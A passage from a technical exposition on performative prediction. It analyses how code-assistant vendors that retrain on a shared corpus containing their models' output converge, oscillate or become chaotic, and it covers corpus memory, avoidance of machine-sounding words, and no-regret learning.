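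The general formula for ρ has one term per vendor, which makes it look as though convergence gets harder as vendors enter the market. If every term stayed at 0.3, four vendors would have ρ = 0.6 and twelve would have about 1.04. On a shared corpus the terms don't stay the same, because each entrant takes usage from the others and so reduces their influence. Yan and Cao (2024), in *Decentralized Noncooperative Games with Coupled Decision-Dependent Distributions*, find the same for a wider class of games, in which the players also share constraints such as road capacity. They give vendor j's influence on vendor i's data a weight, with the weights for each i adding up to 1. When all weights are equal and the vendors have the same constants, their condition for convergence reduces to the single-vendor one. (An entrant would slow convergence if its customers had previously written everything by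 hand, since that would raise s.)

Yan and Cao argue that their condition scales well because each weight is generally of order 1/n. That is a poor description of a market with a dominant vendor, and there ρ rises:

| Market (s = 0.6) | ρ | Actual factor per round after the first |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four equal vendors | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four vendors, one with 70% of usage, the rest equal | 0.87 | 0.60 |
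| Four vendors, one with 90%, the rest equal | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Twenty vendors, one with 50%, the rest equal | 1.38 | 0.60 |

In the last two markets the theorem does not guarantee convergence, yet the loop converges as fast as it does with a single vendor. Suppose the vendor with 90% of usage starts at 0.8 while its three small rivals are already at the human rate of 0.6. The corpus rate is 0.708, so after one round all four models are at 0.708. The large vendor's gap from equilibrium has almost halved, but its rivals have moved away from equilibrium. The combined distance of all four models from equilibrium has risen from 0.200 to 0.216, a factor of 1.08. In every later round, each model's gap shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size.

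So ρ correctly gives the worst possible first round, but it is misleading about later rounds. Measuring distance by the largest gap of any single vendor avoids this problem. The corpus's gap is s times a weighted average of the vendors' gaps, so it is at most s times the largest one. Each retrained model takes on the corpus's gap, so the models converge at rate s or better for any number of vendors and any usage shares. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a retraining map that is linear apart from a constant, like this one, converges from every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of its matrix is below 1 in absolute value. Here every row of the matrix is (s·w₁, …, s·wₙ), and the largest eigenvalue is s.

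Concentration therefore matters much less to convergence than the theorem suggests, and much less than it does to the Nash equilibrium.

### Small steps and finite samples

No vendor fits its model exactly. Narang and colleagues also analyse a gradient method, in which each vendor adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces its loss, then deploys the result before adjusting them again. They prove that this method converges when ρ is below 1/(2 + √2), about 0.29, and note that a more complicated argument extends the result to ρ below 1.

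The lower threshold is an artifact of the proof rather than a property of the loop. In the running example, the proof prescribes a step size of 1, which takes each model exactly to the corpus rate. The method is then identical to full retraining, which converges for every s below 1. With half that step size and s = 0.5, three quarters of the gap remains after each round, compared with half under full retraining.

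In the stochastic gradient method, which is more practical, each vendor estimates the slope from a sample of the current data. Narang and colleagues prove that the method converges if ρ is below 1 and the step size shrinks over time. Because of the feedback, the number of steps needed to average out the sampling noise grows as 1/(1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.9 it is a hundred times the number needed on a fixed corpus.

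Cursor's autocomplete, which gets a new version every two hours or less, is closer to the gradient methods, while a vendor that trains for months between releases is closer to full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues have a finite-sample result for full retraining by a single learner. It applies only to sensitivities up to half the usual limit, and it guarantees only that the model reaches a small neighborhood of the stable point. The required sample grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the data. Halving the size of the neighborhood multiplies the sample by 2 for one-dimensional data and by about a thousand for ten-dimensional data. The sample-size figure therefore has no practical use for data as high-dimensional as source code.

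### Vendors that differ from one another

The theorem allows for different architectures, since each vendor has its own loss function and number of parameters. It also allows for different data. Suppose two equal vendors filter the human half of the corpus differently, so that A appears in 70% of one vendor's human cases and 50% of the other's. At s = 0.5, their models settle at 0.65 and 0.55. This equilibrium is unique and stable, and the gap between the models is half the gap between their human data.

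Training on a private log of accepted suggestions can change how fast retraining converges, because the rate depends on the assistant-written fraction of each vendor's whole training set, including both the log and the shared corpus. If a vendor takes a fifth of its training text from its own log and the rest from a corpus with s = 0.5, assistants wrote 60% of its training text. When every vendor does this, up to 0.6 of the gap remains after each round.

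Vendors also release on different dates. Narang and colleagues model this by letting each vendor update in a given round only with some probability. They sketch an argument that the convergence rates do not change much, apart from constants that depend on the highest and lowest of these probabilities. The largest-gap argument gives a concrete bound for the running example. A vendor that retrains ends up with at most s times the largest gap at that moment, and the other vendors' gaps do not change. So once every vendor has retrained at least once, the largest gap is at most s times what it was. With two equal vendors at s = 0.5 and gaps of 0.2, four rounds of joint retraining reduce the gaps to 0.0125. If one of them retrains only every second round, four rounds reduce the gaps to 0.028. The slower vendor also slows the other's convergence, because its old model's output keeps entering the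 corpus.

### Networks whose losses are not convex

Neural networks' losses are not strongly convex in their weights, and Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample shows that without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between models forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the counterexample by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. Two networks with very different weights can make the same suggestions, and developers will respond to both in the same way. Common losses are convex in the prediction even when they are far from convex in the weights.

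Their result for a single learner has the form of the earlier one. The model converges to a stable set of predictions if

√(C·ε) · M/γ < 1

where γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction and M is the steepest slope it can have. The constant C, which is at least 1, limits how far deployment can change the mix of inputs the model receives. The sensitivity ε now limits the χ² divergence between data distributions, which is the squared change in each outcome's probability, divided by the original probability and added up over all outcomes.

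The χ² divergence is infinite if one deployed model leads people to write something, however rarely, that they would never write under another. Even in the running example, where this doesn't happen, the condition is much stricter than convergence requires. With one vendor and h = 0.6, it holds only for s up to about 0.42, while the loop converges for every s below 1.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for a real network. Full convergence requires that the model can represent the average of any two functions it can represent, which is not generally true of a network of fixed size. Without that property, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence only to a small neighborhood of a stable classifier. They also assume that training finds the best possible parameters in every round. In their experiments, networks did reach stable classifiers. The data were real but shifted according to a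 rule the researchers had designed, in which people the model was likely to reject changed some of their features and tried again. This is good evidence that convergence does not require the loss to be convex in the parameters, but one classifier with one rejection rule is very different from several language models that retrain on a shared corpus.

### Sensitivity that vendors could measure

To check whether ρ is below 1, a vendor would need βᵢ and γᵢ, but γᵢ depends on the distribution map, which the vendor does not know. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces the product βᵢγᵢ with a single quantity, ε̂ᵢ. This is the largest change in the average slope of vendor i's loss, per unit of change in the deployed models, when the slope is calculated at a fixed model and only the data change.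 A vendor can estimate ε̂ᵢ by calculating the slope at the same model on successive corpora. Retraining converges if α is greater than √(ε̂₁² + … + ε̂ₙ²), whatever form the distribution map takes.

The definition covers only the models that retraining passes through and mixtures of them, so ε̂ᵢ is less pessimistic than γᵢ. In the market where one of four vendors has 90% of usage, all the models are identical after the first round and move together from then on. Measured from that point, each ε̂ᵢ is 0.3, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.6, which is the true rate. The original theorem gave 1.08.

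An estimate from past rounds can still be too low, since the next release may change the corpus in a way no earlier release did. The condition also adds up the sensitivities of all vendors, so no vendor can check it alone. This work still assumes strong monotonicity, so it does not apply to neural networks. Zhong and colleagues use their measure in an algorithm that adds curvature to the players' losses until the condition holds. In simulations of competing forecasters, crude-oil producers and ride-sharing firms, the algorithm reached equilibrium faster and with lower losses than five other methods. The researchers could adjust every player's loss function in these simulations, but competing vendors have no common authority that could do so.

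Extra curvature can also move the equilibrium. Hardt analyzes a single learner that adds a penalty of δ times the square of its prediction. If feedback has strength β, each round multiplies the gap by β/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any β. In the running example with s = 0.6 and h = 0.6, a penalty of δ = 0.2 lowers this factor from 0.6 to 0.5, which speeds up convergence. But the models then settle at a rate of 0.4, so they more often use the convention that most people do not use.

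### How much human text is enough

Hardt argues more broadly that retraining finds whatever part of the data does not depend on the model, even when that part is small. He calls this part the stable signal, and for language models it is human text. He proves that if each new corpus mixes human text with the latest model's output, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model's predictions and the human distribution by the generated fraction of the corpus. This is the factor s from the running example, derived here for cross-entropy loss and every possible next token in every context. The proof assumes unlimited data, exact training and a model flexible enough to match any distribution, so it leaves out the sampling errors that cause model collapse.

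The result also covers the realistic case, in which the assistant's share of the corpus rises over time. The model still converges to the human distribution as long as the human fractions of successive corpora add up to infinity. If people write 1/2 of the first corpus, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, the gap shrinks to zero even though the human fraction does too. If the fractions are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the initial gap remains.

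A corpus-wide average of s can hide large differences between contexts. In Hardt's calculation each context evolves separately, so a corpus with s = 0.5 overall might consist of older tasks where assistants wrote 5% of the text and newer ones where they wrote 95%. After ten rounds, the gap in the older tasks is too small to measure, while 60% of the gap in the newer ones remains.

Real repositories also keep their old files. Hardt analyses a pool that keeps everything and gains some human text and some text from the current model each round. The gap then shrinks as an inverse power of the number of rounds, and the exponent is the human fraction of the additions. If the pool starts out as large as one round's additions and half of each addition is human, a gap of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.067 after ten rounds, compared with 0.0002 for a corpus collected afresh each time. Cutting the gap to a tenth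 takes about 126 rounds instead of four. The same holds for any number of vendors that train on the whole pool, because each one's model matches the pool after retraining. This inertia also has a benefit, since most old code predates assistants and a pool that starts close to the human rate is slow to leave it.

All this assumes that human text is independent of the models. But developers learn from the code they read, and if 40% of the human rate followed the latest corpus, the factor at s = 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If people's habits change for other reasons, the models have no fixed point to approach. Hardt shows that the effect of their starting points still fades at the same rate, so they follow the human rate with a lag.

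A vendor could in principle estimate the feedback from its own releases. In the single-vendor example with s = 0.3, successive models had rates of 0.9, 0.69 and 0.627. Dividing the second change, −0.063, by the first, −0.21, gives s. The vendor can then solve for the stable rate of 0.6 and skip the remaining rounds. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails if the human rate or the assistant share changes in the meantime. It would also fail for vendors that release on different dates.

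### Convergence to a bad equilibrium

Models at a stable equilibrium fit their data, but the data may be poor. Suppose convention A is a safe way to build a database query and convention B is an unsafe way that appears in 40% of human code. With ρ well below 1, the vendors converge quickly and reliably to assistants that write the unsafe version 40% of the time. More human text would speed up convergence but wouldn't change the 40%.

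The equilibrium can also be worse than what people do unaided. If assistants always write the more probable option, the corpus rate jumps when a model's probability for A passes one half, so the sensitivity is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Retraining still converges, almost at once, but there are now two stable equilibria. For h = 0.6 and s = 0.5, one is the corpus rate of 0.8 described earlier. The other is a rate of 0.3, which retraining reaches if both models start below one half, because the assistants then always write B.

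Many assistants sample with a temperature setting, which reproduces the model's probabilities at 1 and favors the likelier options at lower values. At a temperature T below 1, with equal usage shares, ρ becomes s/T, so the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only if the assistant share s is lower than T. If the share is higher, which convention wins may depend on the models vendors started with. Further retraining would not reveal that the wrong convention had won, because a model that always writes A and one that always writes B are both stable.

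## When retraining oscillates or becomes chaotic

In the running example so far, retraining has moved the models in one direction until they reached an equilibrium, because more A from the assistants has always meant more A in the corpus, and therefore more A from the next models. Once all the models share one rate, later rounds of retraining never reverse the direction in which it first moves. Since the rate must also stay between 0 and 1, it eventually settles. The models can swing back and forth only if the corpus responds to them by moving the other way.

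*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a game in which the data do respond like this. It proves that the game converges if the players learn cautiously enough and becomes chaotic if their combined influence on the data is large enough.

### Forecasts that push the outcome away

In their model, several agents forecast the same number from the same features. One of their examples is a group of hedge funds that predict a price from economic data and then move it by trading. The outcome is

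y = ⟨θ⁰ − (λ₁θ¹ + … + λₙθⁿ), x⟩ + noise

Here x is the list of features, and ⟨θ, x⟩ is their sum weighted by θ. The baseline θ⁰ gives the outcome that would occur without any forecasts, θⁱ is agent i's model, and λᵢ is a positive number that measures agent i's influence (a fund's capital, in the example). The λᵢ sum to the collective influence L. Because of the minus sign, higher forecasts lead to lower outcomes. This suits traffic, where a forecast of congestion sends drivers elsewhere, but suits hedge funds less well, since funds that expect a higher price and buy tend to push the price up.

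Each agent's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and its loss is squared error. Unless some features are redundant, there is exactly one performatively stable set of models, and Piliouras and Yu prove that it also gives the lowest total loss. Unlike the vendors in the running example, these agents cannot improve on the stable equilibrium by steering. In the notation of the vendors' game, Qᵢ equals λᵢPᵢ here, so the gain from steering reaches zero exactly where the gain from fitting does.

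In each round, the agents update their current weights by exponentiated gradient descent instead of refitting their models from scratch. Each agent calculates the slope gₖ of its loss with respect to its k-th weight, multiplies that weight by exp(−ηgₖ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

For any fixed set of influences, Piliouras and Yu prove that there is a learning rate below which the agents converge to the stable point, as long as every weight starts above zero. (The theorem has some technical conditions, including a limit on how much the agents' learning rates can differ.)

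Their other main theorem fixes the learning rate instead. If there are two features, not too strongly correlated, and all agents use the same learning rate, however small, the system is chaotic above a certain level of collective influence, which Piliouras and Yu call a carrying capacity. Each new agent adds its own λ to the total, so even agents with a small learning rate will eventually cross this level if enough of them join. One agent with enough influence can also cross it alone.

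### What chaos means here

The theorem uses a definition of chaos that goes back to the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. Two different starting points form a Li-Yorke pair if the paths from them come arbitrarily close together again and again, but also keep separating by at least some fixed distance. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting points in which any two form such a pair. The system is deterministic, so the same start always gives the same path, but two paths that nearly coincide at one time may be far apart later.

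To prove the theorem, Piliouras and Yu let all the agents start from the same model. With two features, a single weight p then describes every agent (the other weight is 1 − p), and each round replaces p with

p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(α(p − β)))

where β is the stable value of p, and α, which sets how strongly the agents correct their errors, grows with both η and L. When L is large, some path rises in its first step but is below its starting point after three. By an earlier theorem, a continuous map of this kind with such a path has cycles of every length and is Li-Yorke chaotic.

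In the simulations, α = 20η(1 + L), β = 0.7, and p starts at 0.2. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, the formula takes p to 0.998, then to 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. Both p and the loss were still moving erratically when the simulation ended after 100 rounds. With a small enough learning rate, p converged to 0.7. Both the erratic movement and the convergence persisted when the agents estimated their slopes from small samples.

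The formula also shows where convergence fails. Close to the stable point, each round multiplies the gap by about 1 − 0.21α. At η = 0.05, this factor falls below −1 once L exceeds about 8.5. At L = 14 it is −2.15, so each round overshoots the stable point by more than twice the previous gap.

The theorem guarantees irregular paths only from an uncountable set of starting points, and a random starting point can have zero probability of landing in such a set. In some Li-Yorke chaotic maps, almost every path ends in a regular cycle. The evidence that ordinary starting points lead to irregular paths comes from the simulations.

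It is also unclear how much of the chaos is due to performativity. In the simulated example, the learning rate and the influence matter only through the product η(1 + L), so a lone forecaster with no influence on the outcome and a learning rate of 0.75 would follow the same chaotic path. The immediate cause is that the agents' steps are too large, and influence lowers the learning rate at which this happens.

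### Why copying has the opposite sign

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling from self-negating feedback, with examples from hospital models. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably need to return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return.

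Piliouras and Yu's agents are in a self-negating loop, whereas an assistant whose suggestions people copy is in a self-fulfilling one, because it pulls the corpus towards itself. If the simulated agents retrained fully in each round, they would multiply the gap by −L until p hit 0 or 1. Vendors in the running example multiply it by +s. The contraction factor ρ measures only distances, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the multiplier, and the sign doesn't affect convergence as long as the multiplier's absolute value stays below 1.

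With a plus sign in Piliouras and Yu's outcome formula, α becomes 20η(1 − L). If η = 0.05 and L = 0.5, α is 0.5, and about 90% of the gap remains after each round near the stable point. Positive influence therefore makes the agents converge more slowly and steadily.

The carrying capacity doesn't apply to a shared corpus either. The sum of the λᵢ has no upper limit, but the vendors' combined influence through copying, s, cannot exceed 1 however many vendors there are.

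### People who avoid machine-sounding forms

Assistants could still push people away. Suppose people come to see a convention as a sign of machine writing whenever assistants use it more than people naturally would, and they start to avoid it. Let r be the strength of this avoidance: for each percentage point by which the assistants exceed the natural human rate h, people writing unaided lower their own use by r points. If assistants use A too rarely, people raise their use of it in the same proportion. With x as the assistants' average rate, weighted by usage, the human rate becomes h − r(x − h), and the corpus formula gives

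m − h = [s − (1 − s)r]·(x − h)

The first term in the brackets comes from copying and the second from avoidance. At s = 0.3 and r = 1, the factor is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With h = 0.6, models that start at 0.9 go to 0.48, then 0.648, then 0.581. They overshoot h every time, but by less and less.

At r = 2 the factor is −1.1. Models that start at 0.7 go to 0.49, 0.721, 0.467 and 0.746, and the swings keep growing until the models' rate falls below 0.4. At that point, everybody writing unaided uses A every time and cannot increase their use further. From then on, the models follow a regular cycle, not chaos, alternating between about 0.81 and 0.37. People writing unaided use A 18% of the time in one round and 100% in the next, although their underlying preference stays at 60%.

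The rate of 0.6 is still the only performatively stable equilibrium in this loop. Vendors that started exactly there would stay there, but retraining enlarges any small departure from it.

Swings grow only if r is above (1 + s)/(1 − s), which is 1.86 at s = 0.3, 3 at s = 0.5 and 19 at s = 0.9. The threshold rises because when assistants write more of the corpus, people write less of it and their avoidance has less effect. Mild avoidance helps retraining converge. At s = 0.3 and r = 0.43, copying and avoidance cancel almost exactly, and retraining closes nearly the whole gap in one round.

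### Corpus memory

These calculations assume that each corpus is entirely new. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. They replace the distribution map with a transition map Tr, which takes the previous data distribution as well as the deployed model. One of their examples is geometric decay:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)·d + δ·D(θ)

A fraction δ of the corpus is renewed in each round, and the rest stays as it was. (In the pool analysed in the previous section, which keeps everything, the renewed fraction shrinks as the pool grows. Here it is constant.)

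If training on an entirely new corpus would multiply the gap by k, training on a corpus in which only a share δ is new multiplies it by 1 − δ + δk. With k = −1.1 and half the corpus renewed, the multiplier is 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so retraining converges almost immediately instead of swinging more widely each time. Keeping just 5% of the old text is enough to stop the swings from growing, though they then take a very long time to fade.

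Small learning steps have the same effect. If a vendor moves its model only a fraction η of the way towards the best fit, the same formula applies with η in place of δ. This is why smaller steps stabilize Piliouras and Yu's agents.

Keeping old data in the corpus slows convergence when retraining would not oscillate anyway. With s = 0.5 and no avoidance, renewing only a fifth of the corpus each time raises the factor from 0.5 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Convergence is then as slow as if assistants wrote 90% of a corpus that was fully renewed each time.

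Brown and colleagues prove a general convergence theorem for loops with memory. Let ε limit how far the new distribution moves, both per unit of change in the old distribution and per unit of change in the model. Retraining then converges to a stable pair, meaning a model and a distribution that reproduce each other, if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

where β is smoothness and γ is curvature, as in the single-vendor theory. In the running example β = γ, so ε must be below one half. But with geometric decay, ε is at least 1 − δ, so the theorem can apply only when vendors renew more than half the corpus in each round. It covers neither of the cases just described, although both converge.

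The condition is this strict because memory can also make a loop less stable. In Brown and colleagues' counterexample, the new outcome is 1 + ε × (old outcome) + ε × (forecast). A retrained forecast equals the old outcome, so each change in the forecast is 2ε times the previous one. At ε = 0.6 that factor is 1.2, and the forecasts grow without limit. The old data strengthen the feedback in this example, although they dilute it when a corpus is only partly renewed.

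Brown and colleagues also analyse a slower strategy, in which the institution waits for the data to settle before retraining. This would be a mistake against strong avoidance, because by the time the vendor retrained, the corpus would have fully responded to the old model. The factor would be back at −1.1, and the benefit of the old text would be gone.

People also react at different speeds. Brown and colleagues model a population in which one group responds to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. They simulated three such groups of loan applicants, who changed their features to get a better credit score. Each group was a copy of the same dataset of 18,357 people. Immediate retraining reached equilibrium in less time than waiting for every group to catch up, but it needed more rounds in two of the three settings shown.

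Delay matters more when people are avoiding a supposed sign of AI writing, since news of the sign takes time to spread. At s = 0.3 and r = 2, if everybody reacts one round late, the swings grow by about 18% per round instead of 10%. If half the people react immediately and the other half react one round late, the swings shrink by about 16% per round, because the two reactions partly cancel.

### Vendors that retrain in turn

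If two equal vendors retrain together at k = −1.1, starting from gaps of 0.1, their gaps grow to about 0.15 in size after four rounds. If they instead take turns, and the corpus catches up between releases, the first vendor moves to a gap of −0.11. That nearly cancels its rival's 0.1, so the rival collects a corpus close to the human rate and moves to a gap of 0.0055. After four releases each, both gaps are about 0.01 or less in size.

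Taking turns works because each vendor reacts to a mixture of its rival's new model and its own old one. A single vendor would get the same sequence of models if it retrained each time on the average of its last two corpora. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of averaging for a single learner. Under assumptions close to those of Mofakhami and colleagues, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge only if a factor like ρ is below 1, and averaging two snapshots raises this limit to about 1.155.

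The improvement is larger in the running example because the feedback there has a known sign. Two equal vendors that take turns converge for any k between −2 and 0, and n equal vendors converge for any k between −n and 0. The benefit shrinks as usage becomes more concentrated, and a single vendor gets none. If one of two vendors has 90% of usage, the swings at k = −1.1 still die out, but 87% of a swing remains after both have retrained, compared with 55% for equal vendors.

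Most ordinary features of a real corpus and market therefore work against oscillation. Repositories keep old files, vendors release on different dates, and people notice things at different times. Avoidance would have to be very strong for oscillation to persist.

### Do people avoid what assistants write?

Academic writing provides the best evidence, since researchers can count words in millions of dated papers. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined the abstracts of about 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and a few similar words became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. In March and April 2024, other researchers publicly identified several of them as signs of machine writing, and those words began to appear less often almost immediately. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favors but which attracts less suspicion, continued to become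 more common.

Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding the notorious words. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have caused a later decline. The timing favors their explanation for the start of the decline but is weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025 across 2.5 million full papers, which they consider consistent with both newer models and public awareness. If vendors trained the word out of their models, its decline is not evidence that people were avoiding it.

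In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) counted 80 suspect terms in 1.25 million articles published by MDPI. The table shows the percentage of articles that contain each of four of these terms.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
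| underscore | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 21.0 |
| moreover | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Oscillation requires a negative factor, which would show up as a word that became more common as assistants spread and then fell below its old level. "Delve" lost more than half of its peak frequency but was still four times as common in 2025 as in 2021, and "intricate" was six times as common. A few forms of "unveil" returned to roughly their starting frequency. "Moreover" fell well below its starting level without rising first, and Thelwall and Kousha suggest that language models avoid it.

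Most of the favored words have not declined. Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, while "underscore" almost doubled in frequency. Bekkerman and colleagues examined a general vocabulary of 14,484 words and found 796 that surged after 2022, but only 71 that rose and then dropped.

The em dash is a harder test, because many readers now treat it as a sign of AI writing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, measured the share of medical preprints with at least one em dash in their discussion section. It was about 4% until the end of 2023, 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. The rise may have stopped, but there is no sign of a reversal. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) also reports a rise in em dash use in US congressional press releases.

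People who edit machine-written text often leave its typical words in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised text from a language model to match their own style. They removed every use of "dive" and "endeavor" but did not often remove words associated with AI. "Delve" appeared nowhere in the study, including the model's drafts, which fits the view that vendors have changed their models.

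Editing an assistant's draft also differs from changing how one writes unaided. Deleting "delve" from a draft weakens the copying term in the factor, and if everybody did so, that term would shrink to zero. The factor would become negative only if people also gave up uses of the word that they would have chosen themselves. At s = 0.3, swings grow only if people lower their own use by almost two percentage points for every point of excess in the assistants' use. None of these studies measures r directly, but a response that strong should have pushed the notorious words far below their old frequencies, and they have not fallen that far.

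All of this evidence concerns prose. Programmers may well dislike some habits of coding assistants, such as comments that restate the obvious, but code that uses pathlib does not look machine-written, and a developer who prefers pathlib has no reason to switch to os.path just because assistants also use pathlib. For such conventions, r is probably close to zero. That leaves only the copying term, which does not cause oscillation on its own.

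## Stability on average when no single equilibrium is reached

When avoidance is strong, an equilibrium still exists, but retraining swings around it. If the corpus responds to the models in jumps, there may be no equilibrium.

### A response that flips at a threshold

Suppose the maintainers of most projects ban convention A from new code whenever assistants use it more than half the time, and require it otherwise. This artificial rule reproduces an example from Perdomo and colleagues. If the model's rate x is above ½, all the new data are B; otherwise, they are all A. A model fitted to all-A data always writes A, which triggers the ban. A model fitted to the all-B data that follow never writes A, which restores the requirement to use A. Retraining therefore makes the rate alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No rate is stable, because the best reply to any rate up to ½ is 1, and the best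 reply to any higher rate is 0.

Such jumps occur wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. An assistant that always writes its more probable option also creates a jump, but in the direction of copying, which is why the earlier example had two stable equilibria rather than none.

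### Equilibria that exist but are hard to find

If the parameters are bounded and the data respond continuously, a stable model always exists, however strong the response. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class and include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

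One of their constructions is short enough to give here. Take squared loss, and let the data be z = g(x) for some function g. Retraining turns x into g(x), so a stable model is a point that g leaves where it is. Now take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

The functions g and T have the same fixed points. But when λ is small, g moves two nearby models apart by hardly any more than they already were, so ρ is barely above 1. (The cost is precision. The smaller λ is, the more exactly one must solve the stability problem to get a useful answer about T.)

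The hard cases arise only in many dimensions. With a single convention and a continuous response, a vendor could find the stable rate by testing values and halving the range each time. This doesn't work with thousands of conventions that affect one another. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the data only through rounds of retraining needs exponentially many rounds. Unlike the PPAD result, this one doesn't depend on an unproven assumption about computation, and it matters more to a vendor limited mainly by how many releases it can make. Both results concern worst cases, though. A corpus that responds only by copying isn't one of them, since the running example converges for every assistant share below 1.

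### Regret

One can avoid these obstacles by requiring only that each vendor do well on average over many releases, rather than that each model be the best fit to the data it helped produce.

Let zₜ be the data that vendor i sees in round t, and xᵢ,ₜ the model it had deployed. The vendor's **regret** after T rounds is

Regretᵢ(T) = Σₜ ℓᵢ(xᵢ,ₜ; zₜ) − the lowest value of Σₜ ℓᵢ(x; zₜ) for any one fixed model x

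A vendor's regret is its extra loss compared with the best single model it could have kept throughout, judged with hindsight on the same data. In the threshold example, plain retraining is wrong about every item, so with the loss ½(z − x)² it loses 0.5 per round. A model fixed at ½ would have lost 0.125, so the regret stays at 0.375 per round.

A **no-regret algorithm** chooses models so that regret divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of data. This includes sequences picked by an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data for it. Training on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is one for any convex loss, provided the gradients and the parameter range are bounded.

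### The theorem for several vendors

A stable mixture is a probability distribution μ over whole sets of models. It is stable to within a tolerance τ if, for every vendor i and every fixed alternative x̂ᵢ,

average of ℓᵢ(xᵢ; z) ≤ average of ℓᵢ(x̂ᵢ; z) + τ

where both averages draw a set of models x from μ and then draw z from Dᵢ(x). The data on the right are still those that the original models produced, so this is an averaged form of performative stability and not of Nash equilibrium.

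Farina and Perdomo prove that if every vendor uses a no-regret algorithm, the uniform mixture over the joint history is stable to within the largest of the vendors' average regrets, on average over the sampling of the data. To draw from this mixture, one picks a past round at random and takes every vendor's model from that round. The models must come from the same round because each round's data depended on all the vendors' models together.

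The proof fixes one vendor and one alternative model, and compares their expected losses over the history. It splits the difference into two parts:

- The first part is the gap between expected losses and the losses on the data actually drawn. Each round's models are fixed before that round's data arrive, so this gap is zero on average whatever happened before. (It behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets, which mathematicians call a martingale.)
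- The second part is the difference in loss on the data actually drawn. By the definition of regret, it is at most the vendor's regret divided by T.

The theorem does not depend on how sensitive the data is to the models, because the regret guarantee already covers data chosen by an opponent, and a corpus that reacts to the models can be no worse than that. It also does not depend on the number of vendors, since each vendor can treat its rivals as part of whatever produces the data. Farina and Perdomo contrast this with Narang and colleagues' condition on ρ, which can get harder to meet as players join. On a shared corpus, new entrants need not slow convergence anyway, so the theorem's greater advantage there is that it allows the data to change discontinuously in response to the models.

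However, the bound on average regret shrinks slowly. For the squared loss of the running example, with rates between 0 and 1, the bound after T releases is (1 + ln T)/(2T). That is about 0.17 after ten releases and 0.03 after a hundred, while the average loss at the stable equilibrium is only 0.12. A vendor that releases a model every three months would need 25 years to make a hundred releases.

### Training on everything so far

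Farina and Perdomo rework the threshold example with a learner that trains on its whole history. Each new model's rate is then the average of all the data so far. If the first model never writes A, the rates run

0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, 4/7, …

and settle towards ½. The new data still flip completely in every round, from all A to all B and back. But a model near ½ is the best fixed reply to data that are A half the time, so the average regret falls, to 0.097 after ten rounds and 0.013 after a hundred. Most of what remains after ten rounds comes from the first two models. Any number of vendors that train on this same history would follow the same path, because after the first round they would all have the same model.

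No single model near ½ is stable by the earlier definition. At exactly ½ the data are all A, and just above it they are all B. Only a mixture of a model at ½ and one just above it is stable, although the two models are almost identical.

This is a second benefit of keeping old data, besides the damping of swings described in the previous section. It depends on how fast the old data lose weight. If a vendor's training set weights every round equally, the regret disappears. If a fifth of the set is new each round, the model ends up alternating between 0.56 and 0.44, and the average regret stays at about 0.03. Real training sets probably lie between the two, since vendors keep old crawls but the newest are often the largest.

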